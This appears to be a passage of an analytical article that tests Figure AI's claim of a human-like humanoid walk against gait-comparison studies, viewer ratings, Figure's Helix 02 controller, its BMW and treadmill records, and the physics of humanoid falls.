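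Their measure of success is also too loose to detect whether a step is human-like. A movement counts as a failure if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot strays more than 25 cm from the recording, so a robot that landed flat-footed on every step would still pass. The position errors don't measure the foot's angle either, so they can be low whether or not the robot lands flat-footed.

SONIC's reward penalizes jerky commands, shaking and hard foot movements, but not power use. Luo and colleagues list energy efficiency among the questions they haven't properly addressed, and report no cost of transport.

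They argue that frame-by-frame tracking scales better than AMP because every frame gives the policy an exact target, while the task of AMP's scoring network gets harder as the recordings become more varied, and the policy may then copy only a few of them. This argument is reasonable for a robot that has to dance and crawl as well as walk. It is much weaker for a single walk, since Choi's team got a more upright, energy-efficient gait from 14 minutes of recordings.

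### Rewarding both imitation and low power

These experiments make Figure's combination of rewards look sensible. BRUCE learned to save energy without learning heel-to-toe steps, so a company that wants those steps should probably reward them directly or train the robot on examples of human walking. But if two gaits look equally human, imitation alone does not favor the one that uses less energy.

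The two goals also seem to conflict less than the invented example assumed, in which a shuffle used 250 W and a human-like walk used 300 W. On the G1, the more human-like walk used less energy. This gives some support to Peng and colleagues' suggestion that human movement has useful properties that engineers needn't specify. The ordinary policy's crouched, rapid steps evidently used more energy than necessary, even though training had penalised power from the start. Trial and error had settled on that gait, and adding the recordings led to a more efficient one.

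However, none of the three teams compared Figure's combination of imitation and a power term with either part alone. All of Choi's policies had a power penalty, *ECO* used no human recordings, and SONIC had no reward for saving energy. Measuring what the power term adds to imitation would require training the same robot on the same recordings with and without it. A very small weight on power, as in Choi's ordinary reward, might add almost nothing, while a large one might make the robot fall, as BRUCE did.

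Results from a G1 or BRUCE also apply only partly to Figure 02, in part because the robots differ in size. If BRUCE grew to Figure 02's height of 170 cm and kept its proportions, it would weigh about 69 kg, almost exactly as much as Figure 02. But its joints would need about 35 times as much torque, because both its weight and the length of its limbs would increase. Motors and gearboxes that can deliver this torque lose energy in different ways from smaller ones, so the most energy-efficient gait may differ between the small robot and the large one. Feet and ankles also differ between robots, and they largely determine whether rolling from heel to toe is worthwhile.

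The percentages may also change when everything that drains the battery is included. Suppose a robot uses 170 W for mechanical work at its joints and another 170 W for heat, electronics and computing. If a new gait cuts the mechanical work by 16% and leaves the rest unchanged, the battery lasts only about 9% longer. A gait with straighter knees could save more, because the motors would produce less heat holding the body up. Figure could check this by measuring the battery power Figure 02 uses in its old and new walks at the same speed.

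## Measurements comparing robot walking with human walking

Figure calls its robot's walk natural, meaning that it resembles a person's. Engineers can check this by asking viewers whether the walk looks human, by measuring whether the robot's joints turn through the same angles as a person's at the same points in the stride (kinematics), or by measuring whether the joints produce the same forces and energy (kinetics).

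A robot can pass one of these tests and fail another. An ankle that straightens by 20° with an average torque of 60 Nm does 21 joules of work and drives the body forward. With an average torque of 10 Nm, the same movement does only 3.5 joules of work. Two robots with these ankle torques would look almost the same on video, and both would seem to push off from their toes.

### One robot and 22 people at 28 speeds

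*Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinematics and kinetics of people and a Unitree G1 robot walking at speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 m/s, in steps of 0.05 m/s. The robot used its manufacturer's walking controller, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation, as Figure's does.

The human data came from a public database of 22 healthy adults, who averaged 170 cm and 68 kg. They walked on a treadmill for 30 seconds at each speed. The G1 walked on the floor for at least 25 seconds at each speed. The team recorded the angle, speed and estimated torque of its joints 200 times a second. They rescaled every stride to the same duration to compare the same points in the gait cycle, and divided torque and power by body mass.

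To compare the shapes of the movements, they plotted each joint's angle over a stride and calculated the correlation between the robot's curve and the human one. The correlation is 1 if the two curves rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they are unrelated. The team did the same for torque and power, averaged over the joints, and combined the results:

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{angle}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{torque}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{power}}.$$

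Joint angles carry the most weight because their measurements are the most consistent. But a constant difference between two curves does not affect their correlation. A robot whose knee was always 15° more bent than a person's could still have a correlation of 1, so correlation can fail to detect a crouch.

The second comparison covers work. For each joint, the team added up the positive work and the negative work, which absorbs energy. The difference between robot and person is

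$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|W^+_{\text{human}} - W^+_{\text{robot}}|}{|W^+_{\text{human}}|} + \frac{|W^-_{\text{human}} - W^-_{\text{robot}}|}{|W^-_{\text{human}}|}\right).$$

A joint that does no work scores 1, while one that does five times as much work as it should scores 4. Excess work can therefore raise the average much more than missing work can.

To measure left-right symmetry, they compared the furthest forward and backward angles of each pair of joints. Suppose a person's hips both swing from 10° back to 30° forward, and a robot's left hip does the same but its right hip reaches only 26° forward. The index for the robot's hips is 2 × 4 / (30 + 30 + 10 + 10), or 0.10. A similar index compares the work on the two sides. The table gives the averages at five of the speeds.

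| Measure | 0.5 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.25 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of curves (1 is best) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Difference in work (0 is best) | 3.08 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Asymmetry of angles, robot | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Asymmetry of angles, people | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Asymmetry of work, robot | 3.37 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
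| Asymmetry of work, people | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Overall score (0 is best) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

### Human-like hips, weak ankles

The G1's hips moved much like a person's, and at most speeds its hip and knee angles had correlations above 0.8 with human angles. The ankles matched less well. A person's ankle curve keeps its shape across all 28 speeds, with peaks that grow with speed. The G1's ankle curve looked human only at higher speeds, and at low speeds the peak typical of human walking shrank or disappeared.

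The differences in work were larger. In people, the ankle and hip supply most of the positive power and the knee supplies little, and Choi and colleagues describe this split as stable across speeds. The G1's knees did far more positive work than human knees at every speed, while its ankles did much less. At higher speeds, its hips also did less positive work than a person's, so they didn't make up for the weak push-off. Feng's team suggests that training may settle on this pattern because it keeps the robot stable and following commands without high peaks of ankle power.

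Measurements of the ankle's share in humans vary somewhat between studies. *Mechanics of walking and running up and downhill* found 44% at 1.25 m/s and cites 40%, 51% and 55% from other studies. The G1's shortfall is probably too large for this variation to explain, because its knees and ankles differ from a person's in opposite directions.

The G1 was also less symmetrical than the people, but the averages can mislead. People averaged 0.81 for joint-angle asymmetry at 0.5 m/s, which seems far too high for healthy adults, and their hips and knees scored close to zero. The high average must come from joints that barely move, where a difference of a degree or two is a large fraction of the range. The hip and knee results are more trustworthy, and at those joints the robot was clearly less symmetrical than the people. The difference was even larger at the ankle and the subtalar joint, which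 tilts the foot sideways.

Feng and colleagues report that the robot's gait improves with speed, and they attribute its weakness at slow speeds to balancing, which takes more precise control when the body has little momentum. However, about two-thirds of the improvement in the overall score between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s comes from the two work measures, which divide the robot's error by the work that people do at the same speed. In *The contributions of ankle, knee and hip joint work*, Montgomery and Grabowski (2018) found that positive ankle work on level ground more than doubled between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, so the same error in joules at the ankle would count less than half as much at the higher speed. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the larger divisor, though this does not explain the missing ankle peak at low speed.

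### How far to trust the comparison

Feng's team tested one G1 with one controller, so they can't tell whether the robot's asymmetry comes from the controller or from a fault in that robot, such as a worn joint. Testing a second G1 would have helped distinguish these causes.

The torque comparison is another weak point. The human torques came from motion capture and force plates, while the robot's were estimates, and any error in them affects the calculated power and work. The joint angles don't depend on these estimates, so the missing ankle peak is a more reliable finding than the exact amount of excess work at the knee.

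The team also had no sensors under the robot's feet, so it inferred the start of each stride from sudden changes in the robot's ankle angle. If that timing was off by 10% of a stride, a perfect correlation would drop to 0.81 for a smooth curve with one peak per stride and to 0.31 for one with two peaks. Timing errors could therefore make the robot's power curves, which have several peaks, look less similar to human ones than they were.

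People walked on a treadmill because they can't hold an exact speed on open ground. The robot walked on the floor because it drifted sideways without vision and could have stepped off a treadmill. People walk slightly differently on a treadmill, but this difference in setup probably matters less than the other problems. The G1 is only about 1.3 m tall, so 0.5 m/s for it is roughly equivalent to 0.57 m/s for an adult. Its trouble at low speed therefore isn't due to walking more slowly for its size.

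Even a perfect controller might not make a G1's ankles perform like a human's, because measurements of human joint power include energy returned by tendons, as Choi and colleagues point out. Humans also have a toe joint that bends during push-off, and the G1 has no equivalent. Feng's team therefore recommends springier feet and ankles as well as rewards for push-off.

### Closeness to a recording

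Robot developers often measure naturalness more simply, by the distance between the robot's movement and the human recording it learned from. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) call style inherently subjective and use this distance as a proxy for it. Their simulated G1 robot reproduced eight human movements with an average joint error of 0.055 radians (3.2°), calculated after a program shifted the timing of the joint-angle curves to line them up.

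Averaging the error over all the joints can hide a large error at the ankles. If one joint in each ankle of a 29-joint robot were always 10° off and the other joints were perfect, the average error would be only 0.7°. The comparison also uses the human recording after retargeting, so it misses any features of human walking lost in that conversion.

Measurements of naturalness can also be circular. *Predictive Style Matching* (2026) measured naturalness as the distance from a reference clip, and a policy trained to follow that same clip scored best. That policy also fell most often when pushed. The paper's proposed method scored 0.21 for the legs, compared with 0.81 for ordinary reinforcement learning, where lower is closer to the clip. Engineers can use such scores to check whether imitation training worked, but the scores don't measure whether people would find the result natural.

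Zhang's team also noticed that their robots shuffled with flatter feet at low speed and developed clear heel strikes and toe-offs as they sped up. This resembles Feng's result but may have a different cause, because Zhang's human recordings included slow, shuffling steps, whereas the people in Feng's data kept their usual ankle movement at 0.5 m/s. People can walk slowly in more than one way, so whether a slow shuffle counts as natural depends on which people the robot is compared with. Figure 02 walks with heel strikes at an unstated speed in the video, but these results mean it may not do so at half that speed.

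### What viewers notice

Few studies have asked people to judge how humanoids walk, and those that exist mostly used short videos.

*Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the peer-reviewed computer vision conference CVPR, is the largest comparison. The team collected 500 five-second clips of people and 500 of humanoids, covering 11 robot models and 15 activities. Software replaced every person and robot with the same featureless figure, so that viewers could judge only the movement. Thirty people scored every clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (completely human), and the team excluded five raters who disagreed too much with the rest.

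Viewers gave people 3.92 for walking and physical robots 2.61, based on robot footage collected in 2025. This gap of 1.31 was among the smallest for any activity, compared with 2.26 for running and 3.23 for jumping, so walking robots came much closer to passing as human than running ones did.

The exact scores are less certain. The software that reconstructed the figures was designed for human bodies and may have distorted the robots. The supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test* reports that the raters were students and researchers aged 20 to 30, and that even those who remained agreed only moderately with the group's ranking of the clips, with an average correlation of 0.55. One person's opinion of a robot's walk, including a journalist's, is therefore weak evidence.

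*Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* is a smaller study that is closer to Figure's method. In it, 51 people aged 16 to 70 watched videos of three learned gaits. Most of them had never worked with walking robots. On a five-point scale for natural-looking movement, a gait trained with reference trajectories had a median of 4.0, and the other two had 3.6 and 2.3. For coordination between the legs and upper body, the medians were 3.6, 3.4 and 2.2. This supports Figure's use of human references, although each gait had only one video.

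Viewers can also miss faults that instruments would detect. Handžić and Reed (2015), in *Perception of gait patterns that deviate from normal and symmetric biped locomotion*, showed people animated legs with precisely controlled walks. Differences of less than 5% between left and right steps, such as 60 cm and 63 cm, did not change how impaired or uncanny the walk seemed. Making the steps 25% faster or slower did not change this either.

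In *Walking in the uncanny valley* (Destephe, Brandao and colleagues, 2015), 69 French and Japanese people rated videos of WABIAN-2R, a 1.5 m humanoid that can walk with straight knees, heel contact and toe-off. The robot performed a neutral walk and happy and sad walks copied from actors. People who found it more human were slightly more willing to see it in a job such as office or hospital work, with a correlation of 0.21. Willingness correlated more strongly with finding the robot attractive, at 0.35, and had no significant relationship with finding it eerie. The study compared moods and didn't include a crouched walk.

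There is even less evidence on comfort and trust. Zhang and colleagues argue that human-like walking makes a robot easier to anticipate and therefore easier to trust. That is plausible, but *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes an experiment with a different robot in which clearer movements let people work out its goal in 33% less time but did not make them feel safer. No published study seems to have compared how comfortable people feel when the same humanoid walks past them with a human-like gait and in a crouch.

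### A test of Figure's claim

Figure has published none of these measurements for Figure 02. Montgomery and Grabowski offer a good model for collecting them. They used ten motion-capture cameras to record 20 adults on a treadmill that measured the force under each foot, for 30 seconds per trial, with the trials in random order. Figure could run its old and new controllers on the same Figure 02 and compare both with people of about the same height, at perhaps 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25 m/s. If the robot drifted on a treadmill as the G1 did, Figure could use force plates in the floor instead.

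| Feature | What to measure | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Heel strike | Share of steps in which the heel touches first | The same people at the same speed |
| Toe-off | The ankle's share of positive work in the leg | 40–55% in published studies |
| Arm swing | Share of rotation about the vertical axis that cancels within the body | 0.64 with arm swing and 0.20 without, in Negishi and Ogihara's experiment |
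| Straight knees | Knee angle in degrees as the body passes over the foot | The same people at the same speed |
| Symmetry | Difference between left and right steps | Under 5%, which viewers didn't notice |

Engineers should measure the knee angle in degrees, because a correlation with human motion could miss a crouch. For toe-off, they should calculate torque from the forces on the ground for both the robot and people, to avoid relying on the robot's own estimates. They could also record how hard and how loudly the feet land, as *TactileStep* (2026) did with a physical humanoid on several kinds of terrain.

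Figure claims that Figure 02 walks with heel strikes, toe-offs and arm swing, but not that it uses energy as a human does. The claim would still be true if the robot rolled from heel to toe while its ankles supplied only 15% of the work, but its toe-off would then contribute much less to moving it than a person's does.

Figure could test whether the walk looks human by converting clips of both controllers and of people into featureless figures, as Li's team did, and asking viewers to pick out the robot when shown one robot and one person at matched speeds. Viewers who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time. In 100 independent judgements, guessing gives between 40 and 60 correct answers about 95% of the time, so 75 correct answers would show that the robot is still recognisable. Comparing the results for the old and new controllers would show how much the new training achieved.

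Figure also says that every robot in its fleet has the same human-like walk. To support that claim, it would have to repeat the measurements on at least ten robots picked at random, including worn ones. Because people also walk differently from one another, a reasonable standard would be for every robot to stay within the range of the human walkers on each feature, on both dry and slippery floors.

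## What Figure's robots have done since on stairs, in a factory and on a treadmill

Ten months after showing its natural walk, Figure announced a controller for the robot's whole body, and has since connected it to the robot's cameras. Its robots have also spent many hours in a car factory and on a treadmill. Those hours are better evidence of reliability than a short video, but Figure kept nearly all the records itself.

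### One controller for the whole body

Helix 02, which Figure announced in January 2026, controls the robot with three neural networks that run at different speeds. System 2 interprets the scene and instructions such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". System 1 combines the result with camera images, touch and proprioception, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 sends the motors 1,000 commands a second to move the joints toward those targets while keeping the robot balanced.

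System 0 has 10 million parameters, which is small for a modern neural network, but it has to produce each command within a thousandth of a second. If it uses every parameter once per command, it does 10 billion multiplications a second, well below the trillions that graphics processors can do.

Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human motion retargeted to the robot's joints. Training ran in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments, about 50 times as many as Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal in 2021. The change in what training rewards matters more than the increase in scale.

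The March 2025 policy learned only to walk. It followed a walking command, in a style influenced by human recordings. To make the same policy crouch, engineers would have needed to add another command, perhaps for hip height, and a reward for following it. Reaching for a shelf would have needed still more commands and rewards. These rewards can also conflict, since leaning towards a shelf takes the robot out of the upright posture that a walking reward usually favours.

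System 0's task is to copy human movement. A reward for staying close to human motion can cover walking, turning, crouching and reaching, so engineers can add a skill by adding recordings of it. NVIDIA's SONIC works in much the same way. The recordings can also include transitions between these movements, such as taking a step while bending down. Older systems often walk, stop, stabilise and only then reach, with a different controller for each stage.

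A human-like walk now depends partly on System 1, because System 0 follows the targets System 1 sends it. Figure doesn't mention power consumption in its description of System 0, so it is unclear whether training still penalises wasted energy.

Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code but doesn't break that total down. A neural network had already learned to walk in March 2025, so much of the remaining code may have handled standing, reaching and switching between controllers. The line count gives some idea of the work that went into the older system, but it has little to do with reliability. Engineers can trace a stumble through C++ line by line, which they can't do with System 0's 10 million learned parameters.

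Figure demonstrated Helix 02 with a four-minute video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The robot performed 61 actions without human help, and when its hands were full it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Lifting the door required balancing on one leg while holding dishes, which the March 2025 post didn't show.

The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. Still, a lucky take is less likely with a long sequence than with a short one. If each action had a 95% chance of success and one failure ruined the take, about one take in 23 would succeed. At 99% per action, just over half would. The robot can recover from some errors, though, so individual actions may have failed more often than this suggests.

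### Stairs and a ladder

Until April 2026, System 0 sensed only the robot's own body. Figure acknowledged in *Ramping Figure 03 Production* that the robot walked confidently on flat ground but that stairs, ramps and uneven terrain "required hand-tuned mode switches and operator intervention".

This qualifies the claims of March 2025. The earlier policy had no vision either, although Figure trained it on varied terrain and rewarded it for coping. Figure made its admission about System 0 without saying how the older policy did on a ramp. But System 0 still needed an operator on ramps after training in far more simulated environments, so the older policy probably needed one too.

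Stairs are difficult for a robot that can't see them. A walking person's toes clear the floor by only a centimetre or two, while a typical stair is about 18 cm high, so a robot with a human-like walk would kick the first one. It could lift its feet 20 cm at every step, but that would waste energy and look strange on a flat floor. With a mode switch, it takes high steps only when an operator or a rule selects them. Going down is more dangerous because there is no floor at the height where the foot would normally land. If the other leg doesn't lower the body in time, the robot drops 18 cm and lands at almost 2 m/s.

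The new version uses the cameras in the robot's head. A separate stereo model turns their images into a three-dimensional representation of the surroundings. Stereo vision works because a nearby object shifts more between two views than a distant one:

$$z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $z$ is the distance to a point, $B$ the distance between the cameras, $d$ the point's shift in pixels and $f$ the focal length, also in pixels. Suppose the cameras are 6 cm apart and $f$ is 600. A stair 1.5 m away shifts by 24 pixels, and an error of one pixel puts it about 6 cm too near or too far. That is a third of the height of a stair, so the model has to match the two images to within a fraction of a pixel.

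System 0 receives the three-dimensional representation along with its usual information about the robot's body. This probably makes training in simulation much easier, because a network that worked directly from images would need a simulator with realistic light, shadows and materials, while the shape of a simulated staircase is known exactly. Unlike that exact shape, the stereo model's output contains errors, especially on shiny floors and blank surfaces, where the two images are hard to match. Figure doesn't say how it prepared System 0 for these errors.

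Figure says that after training on thousands of randomised terrains, the network climbed real stairs in different lighting without further tuning. The company concludes that the gap between simulation and reality is no longer the bottleneck for this kind of behaviour. But it doesn't say how many staircases the robot climbed, how many attempts it made or how often it fell. Stairs need a low error rate, because a robot that misplaced its foot on one stair in 100 would do so on about one 12-stair flight in nine.

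In August 2026 Adcock released a video of Figure 03 slowly climbing a short ladder and called the climb "fully autonomous". A ladder is a harder test of whole-body control than stairs because the arms have to help hold the robot up. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) noted that Figure hadn't published success rates or test conditions, or shown how the robot climbs while carrying equipment.

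The success rates of Helix 2.5, the household model, don't show how well the robot walks, because a chore may fail due to a problem with the robot's hands, its feet or its understanding of the task.

### Eleven months at BMW

The longest record of Figure 02 comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment in which the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3s. Figure estimates that the robot took at least 1.2 million steps and covered over 200 miles (322 km).

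The robot placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where other robots welded them. Each load consisted of three parts, and each part had to be within 5 mm of its proper position. The totals are consistent, since 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, one for each car. The 1,250 hours make 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, which is close to the six months of daily running that Figure mentions.

Figure does not say which walking controller the robot used at BMW. It says only that the job needed "precise yet adaptive locomotion" with quick, accurate foot placement. Figure began retiring Figure 02 after releasing Figure 03 in October 2025. Six months of daily work could fit between March and then, so the robot could have used the new walk for much of the deployment. But engineers may have been reluctant to replace a controller that already worked on a production line. The robot's record at BMW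 therefore may not show how well the natural walk performs.

The average step was short:

$$\frac{322{,}000\ \text{m}}{1{,}200{,}000\ \text{steps}} \approx 0.27\ \text{m}.$$

That is less than half the length of a step in Negishi and Ogihara's experiment, and shorter even than Atlas's steps.

The average step can be this short even if the robot didn't shuffle, because starting, stopping and turning all lower it. Suppose the robot's normal step is 50 cm and it has to walk 2 m from a rack to the fixture. The first step from standing moves the body only about 25 cm, and so does the last, which brings the feet together. With three normal steps in between, the trip takes five steps, averaging 40 cm. If the robot also needs four steps to turn around, the average falls to 22 cm. Small sideways steps to line up with the fixture would lower it further.

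The totals also imply about 40 steps and 11 m of walking per car, and an average of only 16 steps a minute, so the robot must have spent most of its 1,250 hours of running time standing. Since both the steps and the miles are estimates, Figure may have calculated one from the other. If it got the distance by multiplying the steps by an assumed step length, the 27 cm is just that assumed length.

Figure had three targets for the job. A cycle should take 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. The robot should load all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles in each shift. No one should have to pause or reset it during a shift. Figure published these targets but not how often the robot met them, and the post doesn't mention falls. A 99% success rate would still leave about 300 bad loads out of 30,000.

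It does identify the part that failed most, the forearm, which had to fit three joints and their electronics into a small, hot space. Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the forearm in Figure 03. The legs evidently had fewer hardware failures than the forearms, which is mildly encouraging for the walk. But a robot can also fall because of a bad command, which wouldn't count as a hardware failure.

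BMW's account supports the number of cars. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka writes that the project showed humanoids can safely perform precise, repeatable work in real production. The announcement has no count of falls or interventions either. BMW's decision to continue with Figure 03 is better evidence than its praise, because a carmaker would have little reason to continue with a robot that kept stopping the line. But a trial can be worth continuing even if the robot isn't yet as good as a worker.

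Fortune (2025) found in April 2025 that the partnership was far more modest than Adcock's comments and Figure's videos suggested. The deployment ended well after that, so the article doesn't show what happened later. It is still a reason to take "contributed to the production of 30,000+ X3 vehicles" literally, as meaning that the robot loaded about three parts for each vehicle.

In 2026 Figure 03 began a different job at the plant, sorting parts into a cart for the assembly line. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the robot stepping while it handles parts with both hands, and pulling the heavy cart. To pull the cart, its arms and legs have to work together. If a 70 kg robot pulls with 50 newtons at a height of 1 m, it has to shift its centre of mass about 7 cm away from the cart to avoid tipping towards it. When the wheels start to roll and the resistance drops, it has to shift back.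 The task suits a whole-body controller, but Figure presents it as a demonstration and gives no reliability data.

### Nine days on a treadmill

Adcock posted on X on 19 October 2026 that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine consecutive days, covering 348 miles (560 km) in 1.2 million steps. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026), the test began as a side project to push the robot until something failed. The time-lapse video shows a power cable attached to the robot.

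The robot took about as many steps in nine days as Figure 02 took during its whole deployment at BMW, but they were longer:

$$\frac{560{,}000\ \text{m}}{1{,}200{,}000\ \text{steps}} \approx 0.47\ \text{m}, \qquad \frac{560{,}000\ \text{m}}{777{,}600\ \text{s}} \approx 0.72\ \text{m/s}.$$

This gives a walking speed, which the March 2025 post didn't, although for a newer robot. Figure 03 walked at about two-thirds of the speed of the men in Negishi and Ogihara's study. It took 1.5 steps a second and they took about 1.6, so it was slower mainly because its steps were shorter. Figure 03 clearly doesn't walk like the G1 that Choi's team trained without human recordings, which took more than six steps a second. We can't tell from the averages whether Figure 03's heels landed first.

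If the robot took breaks, it must have walked faster to cover the same distance. One day of breaks in total would put its walking speed at 0.81 m/s. Figure hasn't said whether there were any stops or repairs, or whether one robot walked for all nine days. In May 2026, when the company streamed about 200 hours of Figure 03s sorting 249,560 parcels, the robots took turns, each working for three or four hours.

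Schock's *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* (2026) reports that the robot was still walking when Adcock posted, and that Adcock published no test protocol or maintenance log. According to heise online's *Er läuft und läuft und läuft …* (2026), nothing was known about faults.

The run is good evidence of mechanical endurance if one robot did it without new parts. Each leg took the robot's weight 600,000 times, which would expose many weak gears, bearings and cables. The power cable doesn't make the joints' work much easier, but it means the run didn't test the battery, which Figure says lasts up to five hours.

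The treadmill run is weaker evidence of balance. A treadmill has no corners, obstacles or changes of floor, and the robot carried no load. It did have to stay on the belt, which Feng and colleagues feared their G1 couldn't do without vision. Figure hasn't said how its robot did this. Even if the robot never fell in the nine days, it could still average one fall every 59 hours, by the same 95% confidence calculation used for the ten robots in the 2025 video. A run without falls would show an average of fewer than one fall per eight-hour shift, but only for this robot on this treadmill.

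A Chinese humanoid, the AgiBot A2, has a shorter but better-documented record. Guinness World Records' *Longest journey walked by a humanoid robot* credits it with walking 106.286 km between 10 and 13 November 2025. It went from Suzhou to Shanghai through city streets and beside busy roads, according to Guinness World Records' *Humanoid robot stuns passersby as it walks over 100 km across China* (2026). The trip took 56 hours, 7 minutes and 49 seconds, without remote control. A team followed the robot, changed its battery 15 times and took one 17-hour rest. Heavy rain stopped it for another seven minutes.

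| | Figure 02 at BMW | Figure 03 on a treadmill | AgiBot A2 outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 322 km, estimated | 560 km | 106 km |
| Time | 1,250 hours, mostly standing | Nine days | 56 hours, with a 17-hour rest |
| Average step | 0.27 m | 0.47 m | Not given |
| Average speed | 0.07 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.75 m/s without the rest |
| Power | Not stated | Cable | Battery, 15 changes |
| Source of the record | Figure | Figure's chief executive | Guinness World Records |

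AgiBot's robot covered less than a fifth of the treadmill distance, so its walk was a weaker test of wear than Figure's run. But it walked at about the same speed on real pavements, exposed to weather and traffic, and an outside organisation certified the distance, which makes it a stronger demonstration of walking in the real world.

AgiBot had optimised the A2 in April and May to avoid falling during hundreds of hours of operation, and in August the robot walked for 24 hours in heat of nearly 40°C. The record resulted from long preparation with one goal, so an ordinary A2 might not do as well. Guinness measured only the distance walked, so the record doesn't show how humanlike the robot's gait was.

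### What a company's own records can establish

Totals such as 1,250 hours or 1.2 million steps can show that a robot can sustain work, and a customer can sometimes confirm part of them, as BMW did with the cars. They can also show which parts wear out first. The forearm problem is quite believable, since Figure had little to gain from inventing it.

Totals such as 1.2 million steps don't give a failure rate unless the company also reports the failures. A robot could take that many steps and fall once, or fall every day. A company can also choose which run to publish. Suppose a robot needs repairs at random times, once every five days on average. It has about a 17% chance of lasting nine days without a repair, but if a company tests ten such robots, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. There is no evidence that Figure chose its treadmill run this way, but a protocol published before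 the test would have ruled it out.

Figure probably has much better data than it has released. By April 2026 it had delivered more than 350 Figure 03s and was monitoring their health, location and status with its own software. Figure says it tracks failures in the field, and that running more robots for longer exposed problems that were "invisible at a smaller scale". Just over 80% of new robots were passing the factory's final checks on the first try.

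Figure could use these data to report falls and interventions per 1,000 hours of walking across all its robots, with separate rates for flat floors and stairs. It would need to exclude time spent standing, because a robot that stands at a workstation all day has few chances to fall.

Le Fil Robotique reports that Figure sent most of its Figure 02 robots to a foundry in Finland to be melted down, because their custom parts took too long to dismantle. Outside researchers have therefore largely lost the chance to test Figure 02 themselves, and any large comparison of its old and new walks would have to rely on data that Figure collected earlier.

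### The danger of a fall

A rare fall may be acceptable on a test floor but not beside a person. When a robot of Figure 02's size stands up, its centre of mass is roughly 0.95 m above the floor. If it falls flat, the centre of mass drops by about 0.7 m. With a mass of 70 kg, that releases

$$E = mgh = 70 \times 9.81 \times 0.7 \approx 480\ \text{J}.$$

A 10 kg weight dropped from almost 5 m would have the same energy. Walking at 0.72 m/s adds only about 18 J. If the robot toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

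A 70 kg person who falls releases just as much energy, but people are softer and usually bend, step or put out their hands. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who cofounded iRobot and later a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that a robot's motors add to the danger. Humanoids recover from a stumble by driving their legs hard against the ground. If the recovery fails and the feet leave the floor, the legs can swing with that energy and hit someone nearby. Brooks therefore advises people to stay at least 3 m from a full-size walking humanoid.

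Brooks also warns against judging large robots by small ones. Doubling every length makes a robot eight times as heavy, and he concludes that it needs eight times as much energy to move. A fall would release 16 times as much energy, because the centre of mass also drops twice as far. A robot half as tall as Figure 02 with the same proportions would release only 30 J, so people who are comfortable standing next to a child-sized humanoid can't assume that Figure 02 is as safe.

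He thinks the large companies have mostly added reinforcement learning to controllers based on the zero-moment point. That fits Figure less well, because Figure describes its walk as learned end to end. But the danger doesn't depend on this, because a learned controller also needs strong motors to recover from a stumble, and training that rewards recovery may teach it to use them forcefully.

An emergency stop, the usual safety measure, can make a humanoid collapse, whereas a wheeled robot that loses power generally stays where it is. A slow, crouching robot that is balanced at every moment might be able to freeze in place, but one with a more human walk falls forward for part of each step and has to take another step before it can stop. Figure has written software that lets a robot reduce its performance or recover safely after a non-critical fault. This could help with an overheating joint,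 but not with a sudden loss of all power.

Figure 03 also has soft components that Adcock says are designed for safety. Padding reduces the force of an impact by spreading it over a longer distance. If a tenth of the 480 J went into someone's shoulder and the robot's surface stopped within half a centimetre, the average force would be 9,600 newtons. Padding that extended the stopping distance to 3 cm would reduce the force to 1,600 newtons, which is still about the weight of 160 kg.

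Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, answered Brooks more directly. A commenter writing for the company under his essay agreed that safety standards for industrial robots need to expand to cover humanoids. In the meantime, Agility keeps its robots in work cells away from people, as factories already do with other industrial robots. The commenter called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its cell "a conservative timeline". Brooks told the commenter not to expect it that soon. He was once too close to a Digit when it fell, and he hasn't gone near a walking one since.

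About a year later, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a 1.8 m robot designed to move loads alongside employees in warehouses and factories, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit 5* (2026). It weighs 129 kg, and if its centre of mass drops in proportion to its height, a fall would release about 940 J, almost twice as much as a fall by Figure 02. Because this makes a fall more dangerous, Agility has to prevent the robot from falling near people.
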